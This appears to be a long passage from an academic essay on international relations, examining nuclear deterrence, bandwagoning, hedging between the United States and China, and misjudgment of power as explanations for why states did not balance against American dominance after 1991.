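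The argument is weakest for Germany and Japan. They were two of the richest potential challengers, and neither had a nuclear deterrent of its own. The United States promised to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons, but that promise protected them against Russia, China and North Korea and could not have protected them against the United States itself. Nuclear weapons therefore help explain German and Japanese restraint only if we also assume neither country saw the United States as a threat.

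### Could the United States have disarmed Russia?

A deterrent protects a state only if enough of it would survive an attack to retaliate. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, argued that the Russian and Chinese arsenals no longer met this standard. During the Cold War, neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, a stalemate that strategists called mutual assured destruction. Lieber and Press thought the stalemate was ending and the United States would soon have nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy all of an enemy's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike.

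They described a decaying Russian force. Russia's missile submarines had made about 60 patrols in 1990 but only about two a year since 2000, so all nine were in port most of the time. Its bombers used only two bases, and its mobile missiles rarely left their garrisons. Russian radar had a gap facing the Pacific, through which missiles from American submarines might arrive without warning. Meanwhile, the United States had made its missiles more accurate and fitted many with more powerful warheads.

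Lieber and Press then modelled a surprise attack using standard unclassified formulas. They aimed the most accurate American weapons at the hardest targets, and the fastest-arriving weapons at the Russian forces that could react most quickly. The modelled attack used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets and had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held when they made American weapons 20 per cent less accurate, when they assumed only 70 per cent of the weapons worked, and when they made Russian missile silos 50 per cent harder to destroy.

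China looked even more vulnerable. By their account, it had 18 missiles that could reach the continental United States, all in fixed positions. It kept the warheads in storage and the missiles unfuelled, and fuelling them took about two hours.

Lieber and Press did not say that an attack was likely or certain to work. In a longer academic version, *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006), they expected a strike would probably fail if Russian forces were already on alert. James Wirtz centred his criticism on this point in an exchange of letters, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007). He argued that an American president would have no reason to attack Russia without warning in a quiet period. A crisis might provide a reason, but Russia would then send submarines to sea and disperse its mobile missiles. Wirtz also objected that the model assumed Russia could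 not launch before the first warheads arrived, which largely settled the outcome in advance. Even if the attack went to plan, Russia would still have shorter-range nuclear weapons to use against American bases in Europe and Japan.

Lieber and Press replied that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack and hope to have time to react, least of all Russia after the German invasion of 1941. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reported that Russian commentators dismissed the analysis as illogical and irresponsible and speculated about why the article had appeared. Russia has since deployed new submarines and mobile missiles, so the model does not describe its present forces.

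Lieber and Press and their critics also disagreed about how much retaliation is enough to deter. Tom Sauer argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon would be enough, because no likely dispute would be worth the loss of a major city. Lieber and Press answered that governments have often risked more than that, as Germany did in 1914 and Japan in 1941. In the 1950s American leaders planned to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with an all-out nuclear attack, though they were never certain of escaping retaliation. According to Lieber and Press, they changed the plan only when they expected to lose several cities.

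This is good evidence that a tiny or doubtful deterrent may fail when the stakes are very high. But the stakes between the United States and the other nuclear powers after 1991 were much lower than in a Soviet invasion of Europe, so a deterrent that might have failed in 1955 could still have been enough.

### Do nuclear-armed states stop competing?

Lieber and Press broadened the challenge in their 2020 book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*. They asked why nuclear-armed states went on competing as they had before 1945 if nuclear weapons made them secure. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear and conventional forces long after each could destroy the other.

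Craig and Amadae reply that no major war between great powers has happened since 1945, which is what nuclear weapons should lead us to expect. They add that a government can pursue a mistaken policy for decades, as the United States did when it refused to recognise communist China for thirty years. Military planners may also want the ability to win a nuclear war while political leaders do all they can to avoid one.

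Lieber and Press think that American nuclear superiority forced the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to back down in the crises over Berlin and Cuba, while Craig and Amadae stress that Washington made major concessions despite that superiority. Both are partly right about Cuba, since the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

Craig and Amadae are persuasive about war but less so about balancing. Monteiro's argument requires states both to avoid fighting a stronger rival and to stop building conventional forces against it. The Soviet Union kept building them even when it had thousands of warheads. Monteiro could answer that his conditions did not hold because neither superpower accommodated the other, but then his argument would not apply to the main example of two secure nuclear powers.

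### China's growing arsenal

For a long time, China was the best example of a state content with a small deterrent. Sauer estimated its arsenal at 80 to 130 weapons and thought neither China nor Russia would make a significant effort to close the gap with the United States. Lieber and Press expected China to build up its arsenal. They argued that China had designed its force with the Soviet Union in mind, and that the United States was far better at finding and destroying nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union had been.

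For about a decade Sauer seemed closer to the truth, but China has since expanded its arsenal quickly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute now counts 620 Chinese warheads (Choi 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al. 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production. The total has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030 (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). The United States and Russia still have several thousand warheads each.

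Zhang argues from Chinese sources that the size of China's nuclear force has followed its leaders' judgments about who their main adversary was. Many people in Washington instead see the current buildup as a rapid push for parity with the United States. Zhang's account is close to what Lieber and Press had predicted, and it suggests that Beijing still wants a deterrent but no longer thinks a small one is safe.

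If an attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each missile, independently of the others, it would have about an 83 per cent chance of destroying all 18 (0.99^18), but only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying 300 (0.99^300). Real failures are not independent, because one mistake about where the missiles are could spare many of them. Still, a country facing an enemy with accurate weapons and good sensors needs a larger force to be sure that some of its missiles survive.

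More warheads are therefore compatible with Monteiro's theory, which requires only that the deterrent be secure. China's conventional forces are harder to reconcile with it. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's annual assessment called China's recent build-up "historic". In December 2026, a Washington consultancy found that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*). Equipment is only part of a military budget, but a government that relied on nuclear deterrence alone would have little reason to buy so much of it.

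Monteiro's conditions can explain some of this. The United States imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China in 2022. If these measures count as containing Chinese growth, his theory predicts that China would balance. But China began building forces to keep the American navy away in the late 1990s, when the United States was opening its market to Chinese goods and supporting China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Monteiro argued in 2015, much as Brooks and Wohlforth did, that such forces served only China's "secondary interests" in East Asia, but China still thought those interests were worth arming for.

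### What a deterrent does not protect

A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invader. The same threat is much less credible over a trade embargo or a disputed island, such as Taiwan in China's case, because carrying it out would invite the country's own destruction. Michael Beckley, another of Monteiro's reviewers, also pointed out that most of China's vital imports come from outside Asia, through narrow sea passages that hostile countries might control. China might keep those routes open with a navy, but it could not do so with nuclear weapons.

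Beckley thought that a solid deterrent could encourage conventional competition, because a limited conventional war is less dangerous when both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war. Soviet and Chinese troops fought along their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir thirty years later, though all four countries had nuclear weapons. Both conflicts stayed limited, and Monteiro did not think they refuted his claim that nuclear weapons make states more cautious. But they show that nuclear-armed states still need soldiers for disputes over territory.

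A nuclear deterrent may also not satisfy a state's desire for status. Layne quoted the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who before 1914 wanted Germany to have a strong fleet partly for "the general purpose of her greatness". Monteiro replied that examples from before 1945 are irrelevant, because rivalry over lesser aims did not then risk nuclear war. But nuclear weapons can also serve aims beyond survival. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) finds that states increasingly rely on them as instruments of national power.

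Waltz wrote in 1979 that states can safely seek "tranquility, profit, and power" only once their survival is assured. By that reasoning, a state with a secure deterrent no longer has to compete with the United States to survive, but it may be freer to compete for influence.

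## Why did so many states side with the United States, or stay between it and China?

Waltz's remark about tranquility, profit and power assumes that governments put safety first. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that many do not, and that states often join the stronger side for gain, even when nobody threatens them. After 1991 the United States could offer protection, a vast market and a currency that almost everyone accepted. Many governments sided with it, and others tried to keep these benefits while trading heavily with China.

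### Aligning for gain

Walt defined bandwagoning as aligning with the source of danger, which makes it close to surrender. He tested his theory on states in the Middle East and South-West Asia that all faced serious external threats, and found that they usually balanced. Schweller objected that this choice of cases favoured that finding. A study of threatened states will miss states that align only for profit, although Walt himself had listed a share of the spoils as a motive for bandwagoning.

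Schweller went back to the everyday meaning of "bandwagoning", which is joining the side that looks likely to win. Balancing always requires sacrifices to protect what a state already has, while bandwagoning usually lets it gain something new with little sacrifice. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, for example, Louis XIV of France bought off most of the powers that had previously opposed him. He promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some territory, and he paid several German princes for their support.

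The table gives the main types of bandwagoning that Schweller describes.

| Type | Why states join | Schweller's example |
|---|---|---|
| Jackal | To share the gains of an expanding power | Italy's attack on France in 1940 |
| Piling on | To claim a reward, or avoid punishment, once the outcome is clear | The coalition against Iraq in 1991 |
| Wave of the future | They expect the stronger side's system to prevail | Poor countries that turned to communism during the Cold War |
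| Contagion | An outside event spreads through closely linked countries | Arab governments seeking deals with Israel after the 1993 accord |

The Gulf War of 1991 shows how the United States rewarded its partners. Egypt sent troops, and Washington cancelled about $7 billion of its military debt. Yemen voted in the Security Council against authorising force and soon lost most of its American aid.

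Schweller also argued that which side a state joins depends on whether it is satisfied with what it has. In his account, a satisfied state would sacrifice more to defend what it has than to gain more, and it will join the defenders of the existing order even if they are the stronger side. A dissatisfied state would sacrifice more to make gains, so it will be drawn to a rising power that wants to overturn that order. Waltz, by contrast, expected states to prefer the weaker side.

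Schweller's account fits Germany, Japan and Britain better than Waltz's does. All three were content with the existing order, and the United States was its main defender. Schweller's account also suggests why states that disliked the order did not unite against it. He thought such states band together only when they expect to be stronger than the order's defenders, and in the 1990s they had no powerful leader to follow.

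He thought that the major powers were coming to accept the same order and would probably manage it together, as they had after 1815. But Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended that prospect. It is also hard to tell in advance which states are dissatisfied. China was happy with the trading system that made it rich but not with the status of Taiwan, so neither "satisfied" nor "dissatisfied" describes it well.

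Schweller believed that bandwagoning was more common than Walt and Waltz had suggested, but he supported this with examples rather than a count. Most of them come from wars of conquest, in which the reward was land. After 1991 the rewards for siding with the United States were mostly money and safety, which it could offer without taking anything from another state.

### What the United States had to offer

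Ten formerly communist states had joined NATO by 2004. In Hungary's 1997 referendum, 85 per cent of voters supported membership. Poland and the Baltic states mainly wanted protection from Russia, so Walt could count their decision as balancing against a nearby threat, though Schweller could count it as joining the winning side. Slovenia is a better test of these explanations because it was far from Russia and had little to fear from it. In two referendums held on the same day in 2003, about 66 per cent of its voters supported joining NATO and about 90 per cent supported joining the European Union, so the economic union evidently appealed to more of them than the military alliance.

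Security guarantees also saved allies money. Japan spent $43 billion on defence in 1999. If it had spent 3 per cent of its output, as the United States did, its budget would have been about $130 billion. The difference of $87 billion a year is a rough upper estimate of the saving, since Japan might have spent less than 3 per cent even without American protection.

China received no such guarantee, but it gained a great deal from trade. It joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, which gave its exporters more secure access to foreign markets. The table gives rounded official figures in current dollars.

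| | 2001 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| China's goods exports | $266 billion | $1,578 billion |
| American goods imports from China | $102 billion | $365 billion |
| China's output | $1,340 billion | $6,090 billion |
| China's output as a share of America's | 13% | 40% |
| China's foreign currency reserves | $212 billion | $2,850 billion |

China, like most other countries, kept much of its reserves in dollars. Among reserves whose currency governments disclosed, the dollar's share was about 70 per cent in 2001 and still above 60 per cent in 2010. Dollars were easy to use and to lend, and holding them gave governments a stake in American stability. A collapse of the dollar would have wiped out part of China's savings. The United States could also punish foreign banks by cutting them off from dollar payments.

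### Did profit cause restraint?

Profit from trade discourages a state from balancing only if the state expects to lose that profit by balancing. In the earlier inequality, p × B > C + S, lost trade is part of S, the punishment a government expects from the United States. But between 2001 and 2017 China built forces to keep the American navy away from its coast without losing access to the American market, and American imports from China grew almost fivefold. The prospect of losing trade therefore did little to stop China's military build-up, though it may have discouraged an attack on Taiwan or a formal alliance with Russia, either of which would have been much more likely to bring sanctions.

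The evidence from China, Russia and Japan suggests that profit was not the main reason the major powers held back. China did the most to balance, even though it gained as much as any major power. Russia sold little to the United States in the 1990s, yet it cut its forces because it could not pay for them. Japan kept its alliance with the United States through bitter trade disputes and a decade of weak growth.

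Trade also helped to pay for China's build-up. A Chinese military budget fixed at 2 per cent of output would have risen from about $27 billion in 2001 to about $122 billion in 2010. This fits Layne's idea of prebalancing, but the budget would have grown the same way if Beijing had wanted only prosperity.

Profit probably mattered more to smaller states. A country like Slovenia had almost no chance of changing the balance of power by resisting the United States, so even a modest reward was enough to make alignment the better choice. Slovenia could gain a good deal from joining Western institutions.

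But economic rewards have not led many states to side with China. A book published by Vernon Press finds that siding with China or Russia has been rare in contemporary Asia and Europe. The only states that did so were in conflict with a third country and received little American help. This suggests that whether a state has local enemies, and whether the United States will help against them, matters more than Chinese money alone.

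### When trade and protection come from rivals

During the Cold War, American allies bought little from the Soviet Union, so the country that protected them was rarely at odds with their main trading partners. China's rise changed this in Asia. By the 2010s China was the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of South-East Asia, but many of them still relied on American forces for security. Governments risked losing trade with China if they sided openly with Washington and American protection if they sided with Beijing, and many tried to avoid the choice by hedging.

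Scholars disagree about what counts as hedging. One widely used definition, quoted in The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers*, is cultivating a middle position to avoid choosing one side at the other's obvious expense. Kuik (2022) distinguishes hedging from balancing and bandwagoning by several features. A hedging state avoids rigid commitments, insists that it is impartial, and tries to widen its range of partners. It also deliberately adopts policies that offset one another, such as holding military exercises with one power while building closer political ties with its rival.

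Lim and Cooper's *Reassessing hedging* uses a narrower definition, which excludes activities that involve no trade-off in a state's security. It defines hedging as sending signals that leave it unclear how far a state shares a great power's security interests. Trade with China would therefore not make the Philippines a hedger, because its defence treaty with the United States makes clear which side it is on.

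The narrower definition is a response to a common complaint that "hedging" can mean almost anything. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) found scholars using the term for a position between two powers, a mixture of trade and military insurance, and efforts to secure energy supplies or guard against financial crises. In *Theorising the Hedging Strategy*, Gonzalez-Pujol (2024) identifies three rival approaches and argues that scholars use the term in contradictory ways because they do not agree on an approach.

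Lim and Cooper's definition is more useful for studying balancing, because it separates governments that are undecided about security from those that only trade with everyone. But Kuik's list includes economic precautions that also matter. For instance, a state that reduces its dependence on the American market can resist American pressure more easily, even if its military commitments stay the same.

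### Singapore

Singapore hedges by both definitions. American forces have used its bases since a 1990 agreement, which the two governments renewed in 2019 for another 15 years. Singapore has also ordered 20 American F-35 fighters. Yet it turned down formal status as a major American ally in 2003, and it holds military exercises with China, its largest trading partner.

This position has drawbacks. Singapore has trained soldiers in Taiwan since the 1970s, and in 2016 the Hong Kong authorities seized nine of its armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise there, returning them two months later. Singapore kept its military ties with the United States, but the seizure showed that China could make its ties with Taiwan harder to maintain.

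### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates, across the Gulf from Iran, has a stronger need for a protector. It hosts American aircraft at Al Dhafra air base, and American forces there helped defend Abu Dhabi against missiles fired from Yemen in 2022. But China is its largest non-oil trading partner. The Emirates have also held exercises with the Chinese air force, and in 2024 they joined BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China and Russia.

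American officials have tried to limit these ties. In 2021, according to press reports, the Emirates stopped construction at a Chinese-operated port near Abu Dhabi after Washington warned that China was secretly building a military facility there. Later that year the Emirates suspended talks on buying F-35s, partly because they objected to American conditions on their use of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in their telephone network. They did not give way on those conditions, but they continued to host the American base throughout. Washington has since put similar pressure on them over advanced chips.

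The two cases suggest that a state can trade with both powers fairly easily, for example by opening its ports to all merchant ships, but runs into trouble when one power believes its rival could gain a military advantage. Few governments, for instance, will station secret aircraft beside a rival's base.

### What South-East Asian elites prefer

The most recent evidence on South-East Asian opinion is *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey by Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute. It covered 2,008 officials, researchers, business people and others from the eleven members of ASEAN, the region's main intergovernmental organisation, between 5 January and 20 February 2026. Asked which power ASEAN should join if it had to choose, 52 per cent picked China and 48 per cent the United States. The table gives the share choosing China.

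| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Malaysia | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Singapore | 47.1% | 66.3% |
| Timor-Leste | 40.9% | 58.2% |
| Thailand | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| Brunei | 55.0% | 53.5% |
| Laos | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| Vietnam | 26.5% | 40.8% |
| Cambodia | 43.0% | 39.0% |
| Myanmar | 42.3% | 38.6% |
| Philippines | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| ASEAN average | 47.7% | 52.0% |

China had also led in 2024, by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, as the Malay Mail (2026) reported. Timor-Leste joined the average only in 2026, and without it China's share that year would have been 51.4 per cent. In the latest swing, support for China rose in four of the other ten countries and fell in six. Singapore accounts for about half of the net change, and if opinion there had stayed the same, the ten would still have leaned slightly towards the United States.

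The survey gives every country equal weight, so fewer than 70 people from Timor-Leste count for as much as 246 from Singapore. The respondents were not a random sample, so some of Singapore's 19-point swing may reflect who answered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* says the survey is not a full public poll but that many regard it as the best measure of opinion in the region.

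People could choose China without trusting it. Lin and colleagues found that 44.0 per cent of respondents trusted the United States and 39.8 per cent trusted China. While 55.9 per cent named China as the strongest economic influence in the region and only 15.3 per cent named the United States, over half of those who named China were worried about its influence. Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* concludes that the region regards Chinese power as unavoidable but wants Beijing to use it with restraint. Schweller's theory allows for this, because a state may join the side it expects to win without liking that side.

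Only 6.3 per cent of respondents thought that neutrality had become impractical and that ASEAN must pick a side. By contrast, 55.2 per cent wanted ASEAN to become more united and resilient, 24.1 per cent wanted it to keep siding with neither power, and 14.4 per cent wanted it to look for other partners. Asked which partner they would prefer as a hedge, 37.7 per cent named the European Union and 34.2 per cent Japan. Lin and Martinus (2026), in *Southeast Asia Not Choosing Sides but Options*, take the results as evidence that the region wants "to keep all options open".

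### The balance of power in Asia in 2026

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores countries each year on their power in Asia. Its *Asia Power Index* (2025) gave the United States 80.5 points and China 73.7. *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (Shen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports 2026 scores of 78.9 and 73.6. The gap of 5.3 points is the smallest since the index began in 2018. It narrowed only because the US score fell by 1.6 points while China's fell by 0.1.

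The institute blamed the change mainly on American mistakes. The war with Iran had used up weapons and drawn American forces to the Middle East. Marston and Sato (2026), in *United States stumbles*, report that American diplomatic influence fell more than in any previous year of the index, and also blame tariffs and Washington's rejection of international institutions. China was well ahead in diplomatic and economic relationships in Asia, but analysts quoted in CNA's *The US-China power gap is narrowing in Asia* (2026) doubted that Washington's losses were necessarily gains for Beijing.

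No other Asian country is close to becoming a third choice. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Asia Power Index 2026* (2026) puts India third with 40.5 points, little more than half of China's score. Smaller groups of states do cooperate on particular problems. For example, 17 countries agreed in May 2026 on principles for protecting undersea cables and pipelines, according to Lowy Institute's *Making the “middle power moment” matter*. Neither China nor the United States joined at first. But the 2026 index found little sign that such states were acting together in ways that would change the balance of power.

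The index combines many measures, and weighting them differently would change the gap. It also measures power rather than loyalty. If states balanced only against power, a weaker United States and a relatively stronger China should have pushed South-East Asians towards Washington. In most countries opinion hardly moved, and in Singapore and Vietnam it moved away from Washington. American policy probably explains this better than any change in military strength, since 51.9 per cent of respondents named Trump's leadership among their main geopolitical concerns.

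### When hedging stops being possible

Hedging works only while neither power insists on a choice. Suppose that a hedging state enjoys benefits worth H in normal times, but only L if a crisis forces it to choose, because its chosen protector has had no time to prepare. Let f be the chance of such a crisis, and A the value of siding with the protector now. The state should hedge if

(1 − f) × H + f × L > A

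In an invented example, H is 95 and L is 30. If siding with the protector would end all trade with its rival and leave A at 60, hedging is better unless f exceeds about 54 per cent. If the state could keep half that trade, A might be 85, and it should stop hedging once f exceeds about 15 per cent. A trading partner's threat to punish alignment can therefore keep a state neutral, but the threat is less effective if the state expects a crisis anyway.

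The Philippines tried hedging, then moved away from it. President Rodrigo Duterte, who took office in 2016, announced a "separation" from the United States, played down a legal victory over China about the South China Sea, and sought Chinese investment. He later gave notice to end an agreement that lets American troops visit, but withdrew the notice in 2021. Chinese ships continued to press Philippine vessels in disputed waters. In 2023 his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, opened four more bases to American forces, bringing the total to nine. In the 2026 survey, 55.0 per cent of Filipino respondents expected relations with China to get worse.

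Duterte's friendlier policy towards China had not removed the territorial dispute, so neutrality no longer made the Philippines much safer. The Philippines also had a defence treaty with the United States, which was able to help. Vietnam has a similar dispute with China, but it shares a land border with China and has no defence treaty with the United States. It has instead improved relations with both powers, and its stated policy still rules out military alliances and foreign bases. A threatened state is therefore more likely to stop hedging when it has a credible protector.

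A war over Taiwan would leave states much less room to stay between the United States and China. If Singapore let American warships refuel and repair there, Beijing could treat it as a participant. If Singapore refused, Washington would have less reason to protect it. A state in that position might choose the side it fears less, as Walt would expect, or the side it expects to win. Schweller's example of the second choice is the Italian states at the start of the War of the Spanish Succession. They did not particularly like either the French or the Austrians, but they joined the Austrians after an Austrian army defeated the French at Chiari in 1701.

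## Did governments misjudge American power, or fail to act on what they saw?

The Italian states joined Austria after the Battle of Chiari because it had shown them which army was stronger. In peacetime, governments have to judge power without such a test, and they can get it wrong. They can also judge it correctly and still do too little, because their leaders are divided or cannot raise the money. Either failure could keep a state from balancing even when it has good reason to.

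### How governments judge power

Rose's *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* reviewed books by Wohlforth, Schweller, Thomas Christensen and others who kept Waltz's starting point but looked inside governments. These neoclassical realists hold that the distribution of power affects policy only through leaders' beliefs about it and the resources leaders can extract from their societies.

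Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* (1988) follows British officials between 1895 and 1905, when the United States and Germany were catching up with Britain or passing it. No office in London assessed British power as a whole. The Admiralty counted battleships, the Treasury watched taxes and debt, and the War Office worked out how many men it could send to defend India against Russia. When Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs in 1903, arguing that British industry was declining, supporters and opponents both found trade figures to support their case.

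The British navy adjusted earlier than most. In 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of it, wrote privately that the United States could build a larger fleet than Britain's if it chose to pay for one, and that he would avoid a quarrel with it if he possibly could. He judged American power accurately, and Britain soon stopped counting the American fleet among those it had to match.

Wohlforth's *The Elusive Balance* (1993) argues that the Cold War superpowers disagreed about how strong each of them was. After 1945 Soviet leaders gave great weight to the army that had defeated Germany, while American leaders gave more to industry, air power and the atomic bomb. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Khrushchev claimed the balance had moved in his favour and demanded changes in Berlin. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed missile gap, but by late 1961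 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles able to reach the United States. Wohlforth also argues that perceptions of power can change much faster than the resources behind it, as they did in Moscow in the 1980s.

Misjudgments of military power affect alliances. Christensen (1997), in *Perceptions and alliances in Europe, 1865–1940*, combined balance-of-power theory with leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage. In 1866 Napoleon III stayed out of the war between Prussia and Austria because he expected a long struggle, but Prussia won in seven weeks. Before 1914 most general staffs believed that the attacker would win quickly. Russia therefore thought France might fall within weeks and attacked Germany before its own army was ready, but trenches and machine guns stopped the attackers of 1914. In the 1930s Britain and the Soviet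 Union thought that defence had the advantage and that the French army could hold Germany for years. Each left much of the work of opposing Germany to France, which collapsed in six weeks in 1940.

Misjudgment can thus lead governments to support an ally too much as well as too little. It can explain the absence of balancing after 1991 only if governments underrated the United States and saw no need to balance, or overrated it and saw no hope of succeeding.

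### Measuring China against the United States

Scholars do not agree on how to measure power either. The political scientist J. David Singer created the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) in 1963. As Wikipedia's *Composite Index of National Capability* explains, it averages a state's share of the world total in six components covering population, the economy and the armed forces:

CINC = (sum of the six shares) ÷ 6

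The table shows this calculation for China and the United States in 2000. The shares are approximate, and they use the United Nations' broad definition of urban population rather than the index's count of people in large cities, so the results differ somewhat from the published scores.

| Share of world total, 2000 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 21% | 5% |
| Urban population | 16% | 8% |
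| Iron and steel production | 15% | 12% |
| Energy consumption | 11% | 25% |
| Military spending | 3% | 37% |
| Military personnel | 11% | 6% |
| Average | 12.8% | 15.5% |

By this index China already had 83 per cent of American power in 2000 (12.8 ÷ 15.5).

Michael Beckley measures a country's power by multiplying its output by its output per person. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his book on American power, quotes him comparing this method to a balance sheet, on which he subtracts a country's liabilities from its assets. A country of a billion people has to feed, house and police them before it can pay for a fleet. Beckley uses output per person as a proxy for what is left over and for how efficiently a country turns resources into military strength.

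Adjusted for price differences, China's output in 2000 was about 36 per cent of America's, and its output per person was about 8 per cent. Beckley's measure multiplies the two, which puts China at 2.9 per cent of the American level (0.36 × 0.08), or about 0.3 per cent at market exchange rates. A Chinese official who trusted CINC would have thought his country nearly equal to the United States, while one who used Beckley's measure would have thought it hopelessly behind.

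Beckley's figure is closer to the military reality of 2000, when China could not have fought far from its coast. CINC measures size but not sophistication, and Lind lists some of its odd results. The index has the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviets were falling behind in technology. It puts China near parity in the 1980s and ranks India as the third strongest state in 2007, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain.

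Beckley's measure can also understate the power of a poor country that concentrates its resources. Soviet output per person never rose above 37 per cent of the American level, yet the Soviet Union built world-class nuclear weapons and spacecraft by keeping its people short of consumer goods. China's national average likewise masks far higher incomes in Beijing and Shanghai, where about 50 million people live. By Lind's calculation, China had reached 36 per cent of the American score on Beckley's measure by 2023. Beckley took an earlier score as proof that China lagged far behind, but the median great power since 1820 had only 15 per cent of the leader's score.

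### The forecasts about Japan

Around 1990, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. The sociologist Ezra Vogel had published *Japan as Number One* in 1979, and by the end of the 1980s books on American decline were selling well. Measured in dollars, Japanese output rose from about 32 per cent of American output in 1985 to about 53 per cent in 1990. At that pace, Japan would have caught up around 1996.

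Most of the gain came from the exchange rate. A dollar bought about 240 yen in 1985 and 145 in 1990, which made the same Japanese factories look much more valuable in dollars. The Japanese economy itself was growing about one and a half percentage points a year faster than the American one. Even if the boom had continued, Japan would have needed more than forty years to catch up. The boom ended in the early 1990s, when share and property prices collapsed.

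Even a sound measure of Japan's wealth would not have shown how the country would use that wealth. Lind gives Japan 32 per cent of the American score on Beckley's measure in 1980, almost as large a share as China had in 2023. But Japan spent only 6 per cent as much as the United States on its armed forces and had 12 per cent as many military personnel.

### Did misjudgment prevent balancing after 1991?

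Governments had good evidence of America's current strength. The United States published its defence budget, and in early 1991 television audiences around the world watched its forces defeat Iraq's large army in six weeks. In the late 1990s the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, called the United States a "hyperpower", yet France did not arm against it.

Predicting how long the lead would last was much harder. Layne (1997), in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing*, thought that the United States could sustain its dominance for "perhaps another decade" but not much longer. If governments believed this, waiting was sensible. Europe's Eurofighter programme began in 1983 and delivered its first service aircraft twenty years later, so weapons that a government ordered in 1992 to counter American dominance might have arrived after that dominance had ended. A government that underestimated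 how long the lead would last would see less benefit in balancing, even if it disliked American power.

There is some evidence that China and Russia expected American power to decline soon, or at least wanted others to expect it. Both governments spoke of a trend towards a multipolar world throughout the 1990s, and they signed a joint declaration on it in 1997. But by then, on Goldstein's evidence, Chinese leaders had stopped expecting an early American decline, and China's naval build-up began at about the time they changed their minds. The earlier belief may have delayed the build-up by a few years, but it cannot explain why China still sought no military alliance afterwards.

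The Kosovo war of 1999, in which American aircraft did most of the bombing, showed European governments how far their own forces had fallen behind. If they had stayed passive only because they underrated the gap, learning its size should have alarmed them about the United States. Instead they planned a force of 60,000 troops for crises such as Kosovo, and most kept cutting or freezing their defence budgets.

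Governments may instead have overrated the United States and believed balancing was more hopeless than it was. The later wars in Iraq and Afghanistan exposed limits to what American forces could do on land. But those limits mattered little to Germany or Japan, since neither expected an American invasion. Misjudgment probably had more effect on when China began to balance than on whether other states did.

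### Schweller's theory of underbalancing

Leaders who see a danger clearly may still be unable to respond. Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* set out to explain underbalancing by four features of a state's domestic politics. Stangler's review, also titled *Unanswered Threats*, quotes the book's definition, under which a state underbalances if it fails to balance, or balances inefficiently, against a "dangerous and unappeasable aggressor" that could not be deterred or defeated without that state's efforts. A state that passes the buck or keeps its distance when its help is not essential is "nonbalancing".

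Schweller's four variables are:

- elite consensus, or how far leaders agree that a threat exists and what to do about it
- elite cohesion, or how far party, ideology, religion and rival departments divide the leadership
- social cohesion, or how strongly the population holds together and accepts its institutions
- government vulnerability, or how likely leaders are to lose office, or the whole regime to fall.

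The first two mainly affect whether a state is willing to balance, and the others mainly whether it can raise the taxes and soldiers to do so. Problems in one can spread to the rest. In a badly divided society, a government may fear that higher taxes or conscription will cause unrest. Its weakness encourages rivals to compete for power, and they then disagree about foreign dangers too. As a result, the state does little or pursues policies that undercut one another. An effective response requires both agreement among leaders and a public that will accept the taxes and conscription.

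France between the world wars shows the whole sequence. According to another review of the book, E-International Relations' *Unanswered Threats*, class and ideology divided the country and the prime minister changed 35 times. Some leaders thought Hitler was bluffing. Others thought only the threat of war would stop him, and a third group agreed he was dangerous but would have let him have Eastern Europe to keep peace in the West. French policy became a mix of balancing, buck-passing, bandwagoning and appeasement.

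The French response to Hitler's move into the Rhineland in March 1936 also shows how hard it is to separate domestic weakness from misjudgment. France had a caretaker government and an election weeks away. The generals told ministers that Germany had nearly 300,000 men in the area, a figure they reached by counting police, labour units and Nazi party paramilitaries as soldiers. The actual force was a few tens of thousands. The generals did not want to fight, and the inflated estimate gave weak ministers a reason not to order them to.

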